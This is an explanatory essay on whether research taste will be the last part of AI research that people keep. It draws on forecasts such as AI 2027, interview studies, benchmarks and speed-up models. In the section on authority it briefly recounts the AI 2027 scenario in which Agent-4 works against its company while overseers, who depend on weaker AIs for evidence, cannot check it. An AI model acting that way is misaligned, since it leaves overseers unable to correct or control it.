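# Research taste as the last human job in automated AI research

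## What research taste is and what it means to hand it to AI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build large AI models now use them in their own research to write code, find bugs and run experiments. Many forecasts assume that AI will take over the programming first, then the running of experiments, while people go on choosing what to study. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The skill that people keep longest in these forecasts is research taste, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, interpret unclear results, and know when to stop.

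### One turn of the research loop

In a project at an AI lab, someone picks a question, designs an experiment, implements it, runs it, interprets the result and decides what to do next, and then the cycle repeats. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example task in which an AI agent receives a working language model and its code, replaces the model's attention mechanism with a sparse one, trains the altered model a little further and measures its performance. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each word draw on the other words in a text. The computation it requires grows steeply as texts get longer, and sparse attention reduces it by letting each word draw on only some of the others.

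Owen's task begins after someone has chosen the experiment and stops at the measurement. Before that, a researcher might have to choose between reducing the compute that long texts require, improving the training data, and a dozen other projects, and she has no test for which will matter in a year. That choice calls for taste, and so does most of the design. Sparse attention, for example, comes in many patterns (each word might be compared only with its neighbours, or with a scattered sample of the whole text), and she has to settle on one. She also needs a model small enough to train with little compute but large enough for the result to carry over, and a comparison that can separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of the extra training.

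The next step is engineering. Somebody rewrites the attention code, loads the old weights (the numbers the model has learned) and finds whatever makes the job crash. Somebody also reserves chips, starts the run, watches the logs and restarts the job when a machine fails. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, groups all of this under experiment implementation and the rest of the loop under experiment selection.

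Say the new model runs faster and matches the old one on most tests, but does worse on questions about long documents. The researcher needs taste again to interpret this result. The drop may come from a bug or from chance, or the pattern may throw away the information the model needs for long documents. Depending on her interpretation, she tries another pattern, repeats the test at a larger scale, or drops the idea.

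Owen's interviewees described moving back and forth between the steps, and an odd result during coding can prompt a new hypothesis and test. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month in which most of a company's computing power goes into one big training run and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to catch bugs. Teams retest the ideas that work at tiny scale at small scale, then test the best of those at a larger scale, and a few end up in the main model. At each stage, researchers have to judge which ideas deserve more computing power, so a lab relies on taste throughout the month, not just when it picks a topic.

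Engineering can also involve research taste. One of Owen's interviewees argued that when the work is really new, writing the code yourself and seeing all the decisions that come up is part of doing the research well. If so, an agent that takes over implementation also makes small choices that nobody had identified as choices.

### How researchers define taste

Later work on the subject mostly traces back to two short essays by researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Both essays are advice to younger colleagues and are not about automation.

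Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the narrower definition in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), where he described taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. His note is mainly about why people acquire taste so slowly. Finding out whether an idea was good often takes months of work, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Most of his exercises are quicker substitutes for that feedback. A student can ask a mentor to score a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watch what happens when somebody else publishes an idea the student once had. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he broadened the term slightly to include good ways of attacking a problem. He contrasted taste with technique, which in machine learning means things like training models and programming well, and thought taste was probably harder to develop.

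Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defines taste much more broadly. In *My Research Process* (2025), he describes it as the intuitions and judgements that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. Choosing a problem is one such decision. During early exploration, researchers use taste to tell an interesting anomaly from noise and to sense when to leave a thread alone. Once they have a hypothesis, they use it to design an experiment that would come out differently if a rival explanation were true. When writing up, they use it to identify the important claim in a mess of findings.

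Nanda also divides the skill into gut feeling built up by exposure, enough explicit knowledge of the field to say why an idea should work or fail, and a picture of which open problems matter. He adds conviction, the willingness to keep going after setbacks, but warns that people generally become confident well before their intuitions become correct. He compares acquiring taste to training a neural network on very little data, and does not think it is mystical or inborn.

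The distinction between strategic and tactical taste also comes from Nanda, who ties it to how long a researcher waits to find out whether a decision was good. Tactical taste covers decisions such as how to design an experiment or interpret a plot, where feedback often arrives within minutes or days. Strategic taste covers the choice of a research problem or major direction, where feedback may take months or years. In the opening post of the same series, *How I Think About My Research Process*, he counts deciding to give up or change course as strategic and deciding what to do next as tactical.

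Writers draw the line between strategic and tactical taste in different places. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, borrows Nanda's definition almost word for word but counts noticing interesting anomalies as strategic taste, while Nanda's essay calls it a tactical sense. This matters when somebody claims that a model has one kind of taste and lacks the other, because the same ability can count as either. The cleanest rule is that strategic taste picks the problem and tactical taste picks the next step within that problem. In the sparse-attention example, the decision to work on the cost of long texts is strategic. Choosing the pattern and working out why the model does poorly on long documents are tactical, unless the researcher concludes that she has been asking the wrong question.

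### Where the assumed order comes from

Owen's interviews are an early and much-cited source for the idea that AI will automate the engineering part of AI research first. He spent an hour interviewing each of eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. He used their accounts to divide the work into parts and mark how easily they expected AI to automate each one.

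| Part of the work | Expected difficulty for AI | Reason the interviews gave |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning (research direction, ideas for improvements) | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning (experiment plans, priorities) | Unclear | Disagreement over how formulaic it is |
| Writing a first working version | Easier | Coding assistants likely to keep improving |
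| Making existing code faster or larger in scale | Unclear | Mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Easier | People can check a fix easily |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details |
| Monitoring runs | Easier | Often repetitive |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations, and high reliability |

The interviewees expected the start and end of the research loop, which depend most on taste, to be harder to automate. They disagreed about the detailed planning between them, which is close to what Nanda calls tactical taste. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation. The two most optimistic thought that agents would by then be turning plain-language descriptions into finished code and experiments. Six stressed how much a project depends on its planning,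 though they spent little time on it and most of their time on engineering and debugging.

These are the expectations of eight people in the summer of 2024, most of whom said they had low confidence in them. Owen found the eight through their publications, his existing contacts and referrals. Their expectations show where the division of labour in later scenarios comes from, but they cannot show that it is correct. The field has since kept its attention on the same side of that division. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) still described efforts to automate research as concentrated on areas with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering.

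*AI 2027* illustrates this division with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive models do more and more of its research. By January 2027 it has Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments but has the research taste of a scientist at only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Every researcher there now in effect manages a team of AIs.

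In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 can outdo any human coder by March 2027, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The company still keeps its human engineers because managing those copies takes skills that Agent-3 lacks, such as research taste. Taste has proved difficult to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. OpenBrain then uses its abundant coding labour to build training exercises for this weakness, in which large groups of copies must make research progress together.

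In June the best human researchers no longer code, but they still add some value because their research taste and planning ability have been hard for the models to replicate. For many of their ideas, an AI immediately reports that it tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Still, removing humans altogether would slow research by half. The researchers work longer and longer hours, knowing that these are the last months when their labour matters. By September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, which ends a period of about half a year in which taste was the human contribution.

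Kokotajlo and Lifland define the milestones at either end of that period. A superhuman coder is an AI system that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, and runs efficiently enough that 5% of the company's computing power supports 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers. The coding tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking them up or ranking them. A superhuman AI researcher can run in the same numbers and is 30 times as fast as the best human researcher at the whole job, including the parts that require taste. These definitions allow the interval between the milestones to be short. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that a superhuman coder will arrive with some taste, and that it might already be a superhuman AI researcher if coding is the last skill that AI acquires.

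The AI Futures Project revised both milestones eight months later, in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The coding milestone became the Automated Coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. If a lab of today devoted 5% of its computing power to such a system and removed all its human coders, it would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The superhuman AI researcher kept its name, but its working definition is now based on research taste. A lab that had one would show as much taste as if every researcher on its staff were as skilled as the best. The project named the stage between the two milestones "Automating research taste".

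### Choosing well and having the right to choose

Both versions of the milestones measure a skill. The story around them also involves the authority to set research direction by starting projects, allocating chips or stopping work. Scenarios tend to let this authority pass to AI along with the skill. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* briefly describes the superhuman AI researcher as a system that makes all human researchers obsolete, but its working definition of the term covers only taste. A lab could have a system that met this definition and still require a person to approve every experiment.

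Among human researchers, the authority to choose a topic doesn't always go with skill at choosing one. An adviser can decide a doctoral student's topic whether or not the adviser has the better eye for it. Olah says that when students bend their interests into something their adviser will accept, the resulting ideas are generally shaped for compromise rather than quality.

*AI 2027* describes people who have lost the skill but kept the authority. By September 2027 the humans at OpenBrain can barely follow the research, and they oversee the AIs much as a board of directors oversees a company. When signs appear that Agent-4 is working against the company, the safety team asks the leadership to shelve the model, and the decision is still the leadership's. But the leaders rely on weaker AIs for their evidence and cannot check most of it themselves, while Agent-4 already controls much of the daily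 operation. Authority like this can become a formality even if nobody decides to give it up.

The opposite case doesn't require advanced AI. Imagine a lab whose agents finish several hundred small experiments overnight, each raising the question of what to try next. A senior researcher might answer most of those questions better than the agents, but she is asleep and idle chips cost money. So the lab lets the agents choose and asks her to look over a summary in the morning. It has handed over a great deal of tactical authority to systems with worse taste than its staff, because waiting costs more than choosing somewhat badly. OpenBrain in June is partway there. Its best people still have something to add, but the AIs make most of the progress while those people sleep.

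A lab's statement that its people still set research priorities is therefore evidence about who makes the decisions, but it doesn't show whether those people choose better than the lab's models would. Even if a test shows that a model picks better experiments than the lab's researchers, the lab may still ignore the model's picks.

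## Is taste harder to automate than coding? The reasons on each side

Forecasters who expect AI to automate coding before taste mostly base their case on how models learn. They argue that nobody can easily grade research ideas, so models have little to train on. They add that people learn taste by watching experiments, and that it goes out of date. Some also suspect that good research requires a way of learning that current training doesn't produce. Several of the best counterarguments come from the same forecasters.

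### Checking code and checking ideas

Models learn much of their coding skill through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check scores many attempts at a task and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Programming suits this method because a test suite can score thousands of attempts with little effort. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the result. He reasons that anyone who can check solutions automatically already has what they need to build a training environment.

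Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate experiment implementation before experiment selection for much the same reason. Models can learn from a great deal of existing code, and developers can generate more practice material because code is easier to evaluate than research. A test suite for research would have to determine whether a project contributed substantially to its field. In the sparse-attention example, a test can show within minutes whether the researcher's new code gives the right output. She may need a year to find out whether she should have worked on training data instead, and she will find out only if somebody else did that work. She also gets only one answer, but reinforcement learning needs a great many.

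Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes how much easy checking now helps AI agents with software engineering (SWE). He set agents to work, with little supervision, on two programming projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents could check their own results, and they did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem whose starting point was already well optimised, the same system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing its effort among them.

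These are one person's informal trials on projects he doesn't identify. They also complicate the argument about checking, because the agents could easily measure whether an idea worked on the AI research problem too. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they had few good ideas to test, so Greenblatt treats the need for new ideas as a separate source of difficulty.

He also points out that when work is easy to check, the company can use the check in training, and the agent can use it on the job to find and fix its own mistakes. He thinks most of the benefit comes on the job, because agents are much further along on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the developer can check, and only somewhat further along on those than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, a lab that found a way to grade research ideas during training would close only a small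 part of the gap, because the agent would still have no way of telling, halfway through a project, that it had chosen badly.

When results can be measured, agents already make some choices that used to take taste. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training setup for a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, by hand. An agent then found adjustments in one night that he had missed, including some that affect one another. Deciding which setting to change next takes a little tactical taste, and in this case systematic search did it better than an expert's intuition. Karpathy doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

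The main reply to the argument about checking is that much good coding is hard to check too. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of secure, clean code that does what a project's lead scientist wants. No test suite covers all of that, but a superhuman coder must be able to write such code, so whatever training taught it that might, with some extra work, teach research skills as well.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives some evidence for this reply. The company sorted its staff's coding sessions by difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its model Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many staff also thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although not everyone agreed.

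Those figures only partly support the reply. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem is an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which Claude traced to a single debugging setting. The problem was vague at the start, but it was easy to check whether the fix had stopped the crashes. A research direction often has no such check. Two months earlier, Greenblatt found that poor judgement was a major limit on code quality, even when the task was very well specified. So although models were improving quickly at loosely specified coding, he saw them lagging in judgement, the part of coding that most resembles taste.

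Another reply is that a task can look impossible to check only because the early attempts at it are so bad. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher at MATS, an AI safety training programme, asked 12 models released over about three years to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In that experiment, two programs argue over which digit an image shows, and a judge sees only six of the image's pixels. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct version and scored three attempts by each model against them.

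The number of requirements that attempts met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded only as right or wrong, so the skill seemed to arrive all at once. In 2023 the attempts were so far from correct that a check could hardly have distinguished better ones from worse, and the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. The researcher suspects that something similar is happening with research ideas, and that people reject them as not good enough without noticing that each generation of models gets closer.

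That could well be true, but the list of 14 requirements existed only because others had already designed the experiment and shown that it worked. Nobody can write such a list for a problem that no one has solved. The result is a good reason to distrust the impression that models' taste isn't improving, but it doesn't show how to build a grader for new ideas.

### Taste as a stock that wears out

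Olah and Nanda both describe taste as something people learn slowly from few examples. Oliver Sourbut says a team's progress depends on how many experiments it runs, how much it learns from each, and how well it chooses them. He says choosing well depends mostly on taste, a learned feel for which experiments will be informative.

Sourbut compares taste to a stock of capital, such as a factory's machines. Researchers add to it by observing their own or other people's experiments. It also depreciates, because people forget and the field moves on. An intuition developed on last year's models may mislead a researcher about this year's. How fast taste depreciates depends on how well it carries over from one topic to another. Sourbut thinks some general habits carry over, such as open-mindedness and planning for surprises, but even an expert usually needs time in a new field before contributing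 to it.

A simple equation makes the consequences easier to see, although Sourbut himself describes the idea in words. Let *T* be the stock of taste, *N* the number of experiments observed in a year, *e* the taste gained from each one, and *d* the fraction of the stock lost each year. Then:

change in *T* per year = *eN* − *dT*

Taste stops growing when gains equal losses, at *T* = *eN*/*d*. An AI that learns a tenth as much from each experiment as a person does must therefore observe ten times as many to reach the same level. If a researcher follows 500 experiments a year, the AI needs 5,000. No lab can afford thousands of large training runs. It can afford thousands of tiny ones, but the AI gains useful taste from them only to the extent that their results hold at larger scale.

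Running more experiments may also make the field move faster, so that *d* rises along with *N*. In the extreme case, where *d* rises in proportion to *N*, the number of experiments cancels out of the formula, and the level of taste depends only on how much the AI learns from each one. The equation can't show how long taste will take to automate, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI models, but it does show why having AI run many experiments needn't produce good taste.

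On this account, an AI could choose better experiments than people do by observing many more of them, learning more from each, or thinking much longer about each choice. Sourbut doubts that longer thinking would help much. Suppose that an AI thinks longer by generating more ideas and picking the best, and that the value of its ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 ideas is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 takes ten times the work but adds much less than going from one idea to ten. Sourbut accepts that real reasoning can do better, because it builds on earlier ideas. A long search would also help much more if a few ideas were worth a hundred times the typical one. Either way, the AI needs taste to recognise the best idea it has generated.

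The reply is that an AI doesn't have to start from nothing, because models have already learned from textbooks and papers. Sourbut suggests that a lab could also train them on its experiment logs and interviews with its researchers. Copies of a model can pool what they observe, so together they could see far more experiments than any person sees in a career. Sourbut thinks written records would help only up to a point, because much of what researchers know is never written down and what the AI learns from the records will go out of date. After that, it would have to keep learning from new experiments.

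Human taste also goes out of date. When agents run the experiments, they see every log and failed run, while the researchers in charge may see only a summary. The researchers then develop taste more slowly, and faster progress makes their existing taste outdated sooner. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's scientists are in this position by June 2027. Sourbut's account gives a good reason to expect AI to acquire taste late, but it also suggests that people will struggle to keep an advantage once they stop running experiments themselves.

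### One more skill, or a missing ingredient

More practice material won't help if the obstacle is how models learn. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the possibility that scientists, unlike engineers, have to learn from very few examples, and that a model's ability to do this depends on its architecture and training algorithm. Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might not give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Labs might then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models.

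Anthropic thinks it more likely that research taste is just another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes, working out what other people believe, and solving riddles about language. It also argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. New architectures arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A model could therefore do most of the research without an idea as original as the Transformer. But Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

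Anthropic's evidence that models' judgement is improving comes from sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

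Because every one of those moments involved a human mistake, a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all faced the same moments, and it does show improvement. But the comparison covers only next steps within a problem that a person had already chosen, so it provides little evidence about strategic taste.

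The analogy with jokes and riddles is weaker than it looks. A list of skills that models once lacked and now have leaves out the skills they still lack. The examples are also fairly easy to check, because people have explained many jokes in writing and any reader can judge an explanation in seconds, so Wei's rule predicts that models would acquire such skills early. The analogy is useful against the view that taste is beyond machines because it feels mysterious, but it does little to address the concern that taste is hard to automate because good examples are scarce and feedback is slow.

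Taste could also be an ordinary skill that improves more slowly than others. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks models' taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He suggests that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. He estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. This would delay taste even without a scientific obstacle, and a lab could shorten the delay by putting more compute into pretraining.

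### AI 2027's four cases

Kokotajlo and Lifland combined these possibilities to forecast how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They assumed that people had the superhuman coder but were not allowed to use it, and that the number of researchers and the supply of hardware stayed fixed.

| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Time needed by people alone (80% range) |
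|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that cost no more compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that cost more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific obstacle | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that there may be no gap between automating coding and automating taste, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do poorly at things people find easy, such as walking, and well at things people find difficult. A great engineer and a great scientist might also share the same general skills, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know.

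Both cases with new training environments assume that existing methods would work if someone built the right exercises. An AI might manage a team of coding agents trying to replicate a paper or improve on the best published result. It might predict the outcome of an experiment before anyone runs it, or name the most promising discoveries of the past six months using only knowledge from before then. The more expensive version could involve large teams of agents working on projects for years of simulated time. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that finding the right answer to train against could be a huge obstacle. If the methods that produced the coder can't overcome it, the problem falls under the fourth case, along with the possibility that models can't learn from few enough examples.

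The probabilities and times, including the 30% and the 5 years, are all intuitive judgements. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate. Some of their reasons do rest on observation, since AI helped more with coding than with choosing experiments when the forecast appeared in April 2025. They also point to about a decade of progress in game-playing AI, from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learned from far less practice. They infer from this that a scientific obstacle would last for years rather than decades.

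Even so, the best-known forecast in which coding is automated before taste rests on a fairly mild claim about taste. It gives a 70% chance to cases in which existing methods would be enough. It estimates that the step from automating coding to automating taste would take years for people working alone, but only about 0.3 years once AI speeds up the work.

They also assumed that a superhuman coder would exist by March 2027. They argued that most barriers that would stop an AI researcher by then would have stopped the coder as well. That is reasonable, because meeting their demanding definition of a superhuman coder would already take a good deal of judgement. Greenblatt's agents suggest a different path, in which AI becomes extremely good at code it can check but stays mediocre at the rest. A lab might say that such a system had automated coding, but the system wouldn't meet the definition,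 and it would be much further from a superhuman researcher than one that did. Some of the disagreement about whether taste comes last is therefore about what counts as coding.

### Coding and taste as one scale

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, questions whether coding and taste are separate skills. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he describes a forecasting model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In this model, the share of research work that AI can do rises along a single S-shaped curve as AI systems improve, with no separate curve for taste. Kwa thinks of early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and has suggested that coding and taste might be two ends of a scale from small tasks to large ones.

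Fixing a bug requires choosing where to look, adding a feature requires choosing a design, running a three-month project requires choosing experiments, and running a research programme requires choosing problems. If Kwa is right, all of these jobs use some of the same skill, and taste seems to be automated last only because the largest jobs are. An AI would then acquire taste gradually, with no separate barrier between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher.

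Evidence from Redwood Research suggests that a task's length doesn't fully determine how hard it is to automate. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that the horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's own set of tasks. A model may therefore manage a checkable job that takes months and fail at a much shorter one that is hard to check. Kwa's model leaves out this difference because he built it to be simple. He put it together in about 15 hours and calls its parameter values educated guesses. It also doesn't cover what happens after AI matches the best human researchers, when a separate kind of taste might matter most.

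### What would separate the views

The disagreement extends beyond taste to how fast and how far AI research as a whole will be automated. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that, among participants with strong views, one group expected rapid progress to very high levels of automation, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

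Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works, and they describe four.

- AI automates a growing share of research and overcomes each obstacle as it speeds up, so any shortage of taste is temporary.
- AI automates a growing share of research, but each further improvement becomes harder to find, and progress fades whether or not AI acquires taste.
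- AI automates coding and experiments but not new research programmes, so the whole process moves only as fast as the people who direct it. Here taste really is the last human job.
- AI automates existing tasks, but people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Human researchers stay central, though not necessarily because of taste.

New data may not settle which view is right, because each side can explain away evidence against it. People who expect fast progress can blame AI's failures on poor software tools and predict a sudden jump once those are fixed. If AI automates many more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were easy to describe and grade, and that the rest are different in kind. This reply repeats the argument about checking, in a form that no amount of success at coding could refute.

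A record of how successive models choose experiments could distinguish between the views, provided coding ability can't affect the result. *TasteVal* (2026) has a suitable design. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while one fixed coding agent implements and runs them all. The benchmark compares the model's proposals with those of human experts on how efficiently they use compute. Researchers could repeat such a test on several generations of models, and vary how long the results take to judge and how recent the topic is.

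If the main obstacle is that taste is hard to check, models should match experts wherever a quick, easy measure exists but stay about as far behind as they are now on choices that take months to judge. If taste is one more skill, they should catch up on those choices too, perhaps some years later. If Sourbut is right, a model should do well on topics with a long written record, do worse on work done after its training data ends, and improve on that work when given recent experiment logs. On Kwa's view, the size of the task should predict how well a model chooses, and the speed of feedback should add little to that prediction.

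*TasteVal* gives models a problem to work on, so it can test only tactical taste. To test strategic taste, a lab would have to let a model and a group of senior researchers each choose several problems, give every project the same compute and agents, and compare the results a year or more later. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the most senior kinds of research work may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of it. As an earlier sign of when AI will be able to set direction, they suggest measuring how long it takes to move from engineering to running experiments, and then to proposing them.

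## Estimating how much taste limits the speed of AI research

If AI did all of a lab's coding while people still supplied the taste, research would speed up, but much less than coding. Estimates of the gain usually start from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for calculating the most a whole job can speed up when only one part of it gets faster.

### Amdahl's law and a very fast coder

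In a ten-week research project, a team might spend six weeks writing and debugging code, and the other four choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If an AI did the coding 100 times as fast, the six weeks would shrink to a few hours but the other four would stay the same, so the project would run about 2.5 times as fast. Making the coding infinitely fast would barely increase this speedup.

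If *p* is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, the result approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2.5 in this example. The law assumes that the lab does the same work as before, only some of it faster. A lab can beat the limit by reorganising its work around code that is quick to produce, or by choosing more informative experiments, which requires taste.

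### The multipliers behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the effect of AI with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with humans alone. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research achieves what would otherwise take five weeks. The multiplier excludes gains from bigger training runs. They give the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 and the superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of 25.

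For the coder, they assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, and then guessed how a lab would exploit this.

| Effect of fast, plentiful coding | Guessed speed-up |
|---|---|
| The lab can give most of its compute to its most valuable project for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Teams waste less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
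| Each experiment can test more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first row needs some explanation. A team that got all of a lab's chips today would leave many of them idle while it wrote code, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that five times the compute would make the team only about 1.5 times as fast. If writing code took almost no time, the next experiment could start as soon as the last one finished, and the same team might work nearly five times as fast.

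Together the five effects give a multiplier of 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it a guess. If the gain came only from time saved, as in Amdahl's law, coding would have to take up about 80% of a project to produce a multiplier of 5. Their estimate reaches 5 with a smaller share of coding because the lab also changes how it uses its chips. But someone has to judge which project should get all the chips, so even the multiplier for pure coding depends on human taste.

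They estimated the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher in three ways. One extended the list of effects to include a factor of 2 to 8 for having many more ideas to choose from and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for choosing better. It gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two gave 26 and 24.

The first of these starts from a hypothetical in which everyone at the company works 30 times as fast and so has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier labs and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, which gives a speedup of about 7 (30 × 22%). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best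 researcher, then reduced the result because identical AIs would lack diversity.

For the method that gave 24, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies estimated how fast progress would go with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs that more labour wouldn't speed up, and then multiplied the result by the same 2.5.

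Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed, but both use the same 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the speed of a real company, with its mix of people, is the geometric mean of the two, so they took the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5. In the same survey, better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else. So the respondents thought that the best researchers differ from the median more in taste than in execution.

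### The objection from Amdahl's law

Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the multipliers are too high, especially the later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a multiplier of 250 to an AI far better than any human researcher, and 2,000 to artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every cognitive task. They needed multipliers this large because, by Newman's calculation, their median estimates implied well over a century of work for people without AI. He thought such speed-ups would be possible only if AI accelerated almost every detail of the work.

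In the comments, Newman imagines dividing AI research into 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of this objection in their forecast. They imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. If the AI made the choosing instant, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of 2. But if it chose experiments that were three times as valuable, the lab would make three times the progress even with no time saved, and six times the progress if the choosing were also instant. Taste raises the value of each experiment, so its effect isn't limited by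 the share of researchers' time spent on it.

Newman accepted that good choices can make up for some slow work, but doubted they could make up for all of it. A lab also has to collect and clean data, design evaluations and manage training runs, and overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each activity. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well, in which case better taste couldn't compensate for bottlenecks in the early stages of automation.

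Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at every task that would otherwise hold research back, and work 30 times as fast, so by definition no activity stays at human speed because AI can't do it. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once a milestone had been reached. He instead questioned how long it would take to build an AI that met such a broad definition, and whether labs could get such speed-ups from roughly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts.

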